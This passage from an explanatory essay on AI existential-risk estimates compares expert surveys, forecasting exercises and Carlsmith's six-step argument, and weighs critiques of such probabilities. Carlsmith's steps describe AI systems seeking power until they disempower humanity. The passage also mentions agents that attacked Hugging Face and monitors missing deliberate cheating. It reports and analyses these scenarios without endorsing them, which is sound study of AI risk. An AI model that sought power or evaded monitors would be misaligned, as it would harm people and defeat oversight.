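| Delphi study | A catastrophe such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

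The Delphi study gives the most alarming answers for the shortest period, but its threshold, about 1 million deaths, is by far the lowest. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, or 800 times as many. The expert panel also gave a high probability to a less severe event. Its median member gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

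None of these estimates is exactly a probability of alignment failure. People could cause a catastrophe by misusing a system that does what they want, and a misaligned system could do limited damage, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates extinction from irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human influence. It points out that an argument for extinction has to show why scattered populations would fail to survive and adapt, not just that AI could cause an enormous disaster. AI Impacts combined extinction and disempowerment in one question, so a respondent who expects people to live comfortably but powerlessly could give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die.

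### What the survey of researchers can show

In 2023, AI Impacts sent survey invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the team removed those from people it had invited by mistake. With the versions of the extinction question combined, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

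The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% a little over a year later, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest change of opinion could move the median this much.

Wording strongly affects the answers. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers a narrower question, about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question, even though the general question also covered other ways AI could cause such outcomes. In the latest round, respondents' median date for HLMI was 56 years earlier than their median date for the automation of all occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses a similar gap in the earlier survey and warns that such samples may overrepresent people who are optimistic about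 the field's potential.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of how AI Impacts asked about extinction. Katja Grace, who led the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. When her team checked the 2023 survey, most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which is some evidence that worried people were not heavily overrepresented. But this check cannot remove the effect of the question's wording. The latest sample also probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts draws on.

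Who answers a question can matter even more than its wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a median answer of about 50%, before the event, to a question adapted from the survey. This does not contradict the survey's figure, because people who attend a discussion of AI catastrophe are not typical of AI researchers, and the adapted question added a qualification about "unimpeded" development.

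The researchers did not have to name a path or an analogy when they gave a probability of extinction, so their answers cannot show why they disagreed. The expert panel is slightly more informative because its members made separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The panel put the risk by 2100 five times as high in this scenario as in the slow one, and both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters explained that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Their forecasts support the link in MTAIR between speed and failure, but only as expert opinion.

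If those two scenarios were the only possibilities and the rapid one had a 10% chance, the panel's medians would imply a risk of 2.8%. Raising that chance to 50% would raise the risk to 6%. Disagreement about speed therefore affects the estimated risk, but it cannot explain why some forecasters give 20% and others a fraction of 1%.

### Why sceptics and worried forecasters disagreed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with excellent records on short-term questions, and 11 worried participants, all experts in a relevant field. The two groups exchanged arguments and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

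Neither group moved far towards the other, so ignorance of the other side's case was not the main cause of their disagreement. Participants expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

Both groups also thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking. Best of AI's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), a summary of a Vox article on the study, says the main differences concerned AI's long-term future and who bears the burden of proof. When the researchers asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, so many sceptics apparently expected slow change more than a safe future.

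Disputes about the burden of proof can be understood as disputes about where to start. A sceptic may use history as a base rate, noting that no technology has ever destroyed humanity, and demand strong evidence that AI is different. A worried forecaster may argue from a mechanism, in which people create something more capable than themselves, and demand strong evidence that this is safe.

The odds implied by 20% are about 208 times those implied by 0.12%. Moving from the lower estimate to the higher would take more than 13 independent findings that each multiply the odds by 1.5, like the claims in the naive Bayes example, so no single analogy with the brain or evolution could close the gap.

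Paths alone cannot explain the gap either. Assigning a 1% probability to a path with a 50% chance of catastrophe adds half a percentage point to the total risk, about four times the sceptics' total of 0.12%. To reach a total that low, someone who expects HLMI this century has to believe that catastrophe is very unlikely on every path worth considering, perhaps because people would correct the failures.

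### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's estimate shows its reasoning most clearly. In 2021 he gave his six propositions about capable, strategically aware AI systems these probabilities for the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the previous steps had happened:

1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
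3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. *Existential risk from AI survey results* notes that the figure covers only one type of scenario and only the period before 2070, so it should be lower than an estimate of all AI risk over a longer period.

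The third and fourth steps roughly match MTAIR's condition that nobody aligns HLMI beforehand, and the fifth includes the failure to correct misaligned HLMI. The analogy with human evolution bears mostly on the third step. If it persuaded someone to raise that step's probability from 40% to 80%, the product of all the steps would double to 10%.

A different path could change the probabilities of several steps at once. If the first systems came from a brain-like method that improved rapidly, steps three, four and five might all become more likely. Raising them to 60%, 80% and 60% would bring the product to 14%, though none had changed by more than 20 percentage points.

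Several philosophers and AI researchers reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities, with totals ranging from far below 1% to more than 75%. Using the same steps made their disagreements easier to locate. Assigning 95% to every step gives a total of 74%, while modest doubts at each step are enough to bring the total below 5%.

### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on these numbers. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer counts crashes among similar drivers, but there is no suitable reference class for human extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate the risk from a well-tested theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate the danger from an asteroid, but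 nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which they regard as guesswork expressed in numbers.

Personal judgement can still be reliable if the forecaster has a good record, but a record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with rare events. The usual penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 50%, a forecaster who always says 60% adds 0.01 to the average penalty. If the true chance is 0.1%, one who always says 1% adds only 0.00008, despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Detecting such a small increase would take an enormous number of forecasts.

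Forecasters' records on AI progress do not settle the matter either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it later predicted 2025 developments slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters can also agree about next year's AI test scores and still disagree about what will happen once HLMI exists.

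Some of the people who give estimates also doubt them. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said of the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He still thought 10% was not unreasonable. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger gives a figure above 10% for the same period. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60% to 80%, others considered it low, and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it.

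The usual reply is that people have to make decisions anyway, and in every decision they treat the risk as either large enough to act on or too small. A government that declines to estimate the risk and changes nothing is in effect treating it as too small. Scott Alexander has used a similar argument to defend giving probabilities without a reference class. People can express their beliefs more precisely with a number than with a word like "unlikely", and giving a number need not imply that they have much evidence for it.

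A rough estimate is enough for many decisions. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1,000 billion. The measure is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. That holds whether the true figure is 5% or 20%, but not if it is close to the sceptics' 0.12%.

The same calculation shows why Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of basing policy on such estimates. If the loss were a thousand times larger, the threshold would fall to 0.001%, and even the sceptics' estimate would justify the measure. When the stakes are extreme enough, almost any probability above zero can seem to justify almost any cost. They prefer policies that do not depend on the estimate, such as better security for hospitals, which would be useful even if the risk from misaligned AI were negligible. This approach works for cheap measures with other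 benefits, but it is less useful for costly ones, such as a long pause in training, where the choice depends on how large the risk is.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should take the difference between 10% and 15% seriously, and a single headline figure leaves out how much the result depends on wording and on who answered. But this objection is weaker against a model used to find out which assumptions matter. Someone can swap the paths, or count overlapping analogies only once, and see whether the conclusion changes. A conclusion that stays the same does not depend on precise inputs, while a change shows which assumption needs more evidence.

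Sienicki and Sienicki want to keep the pathways separate and decline to give a probability of extinction. They recommend studying intermediate quantities that researchers can test, some of which correspond to MTAIR's conditions. Researchers can already measure how often a monitor misses deliberate cheating, how long developers take to notice and repair a fault, and whether the repair still works after further training. Such measurements would narrow the probability range for correcting an AI system afterwards, at least for systems like those tested.
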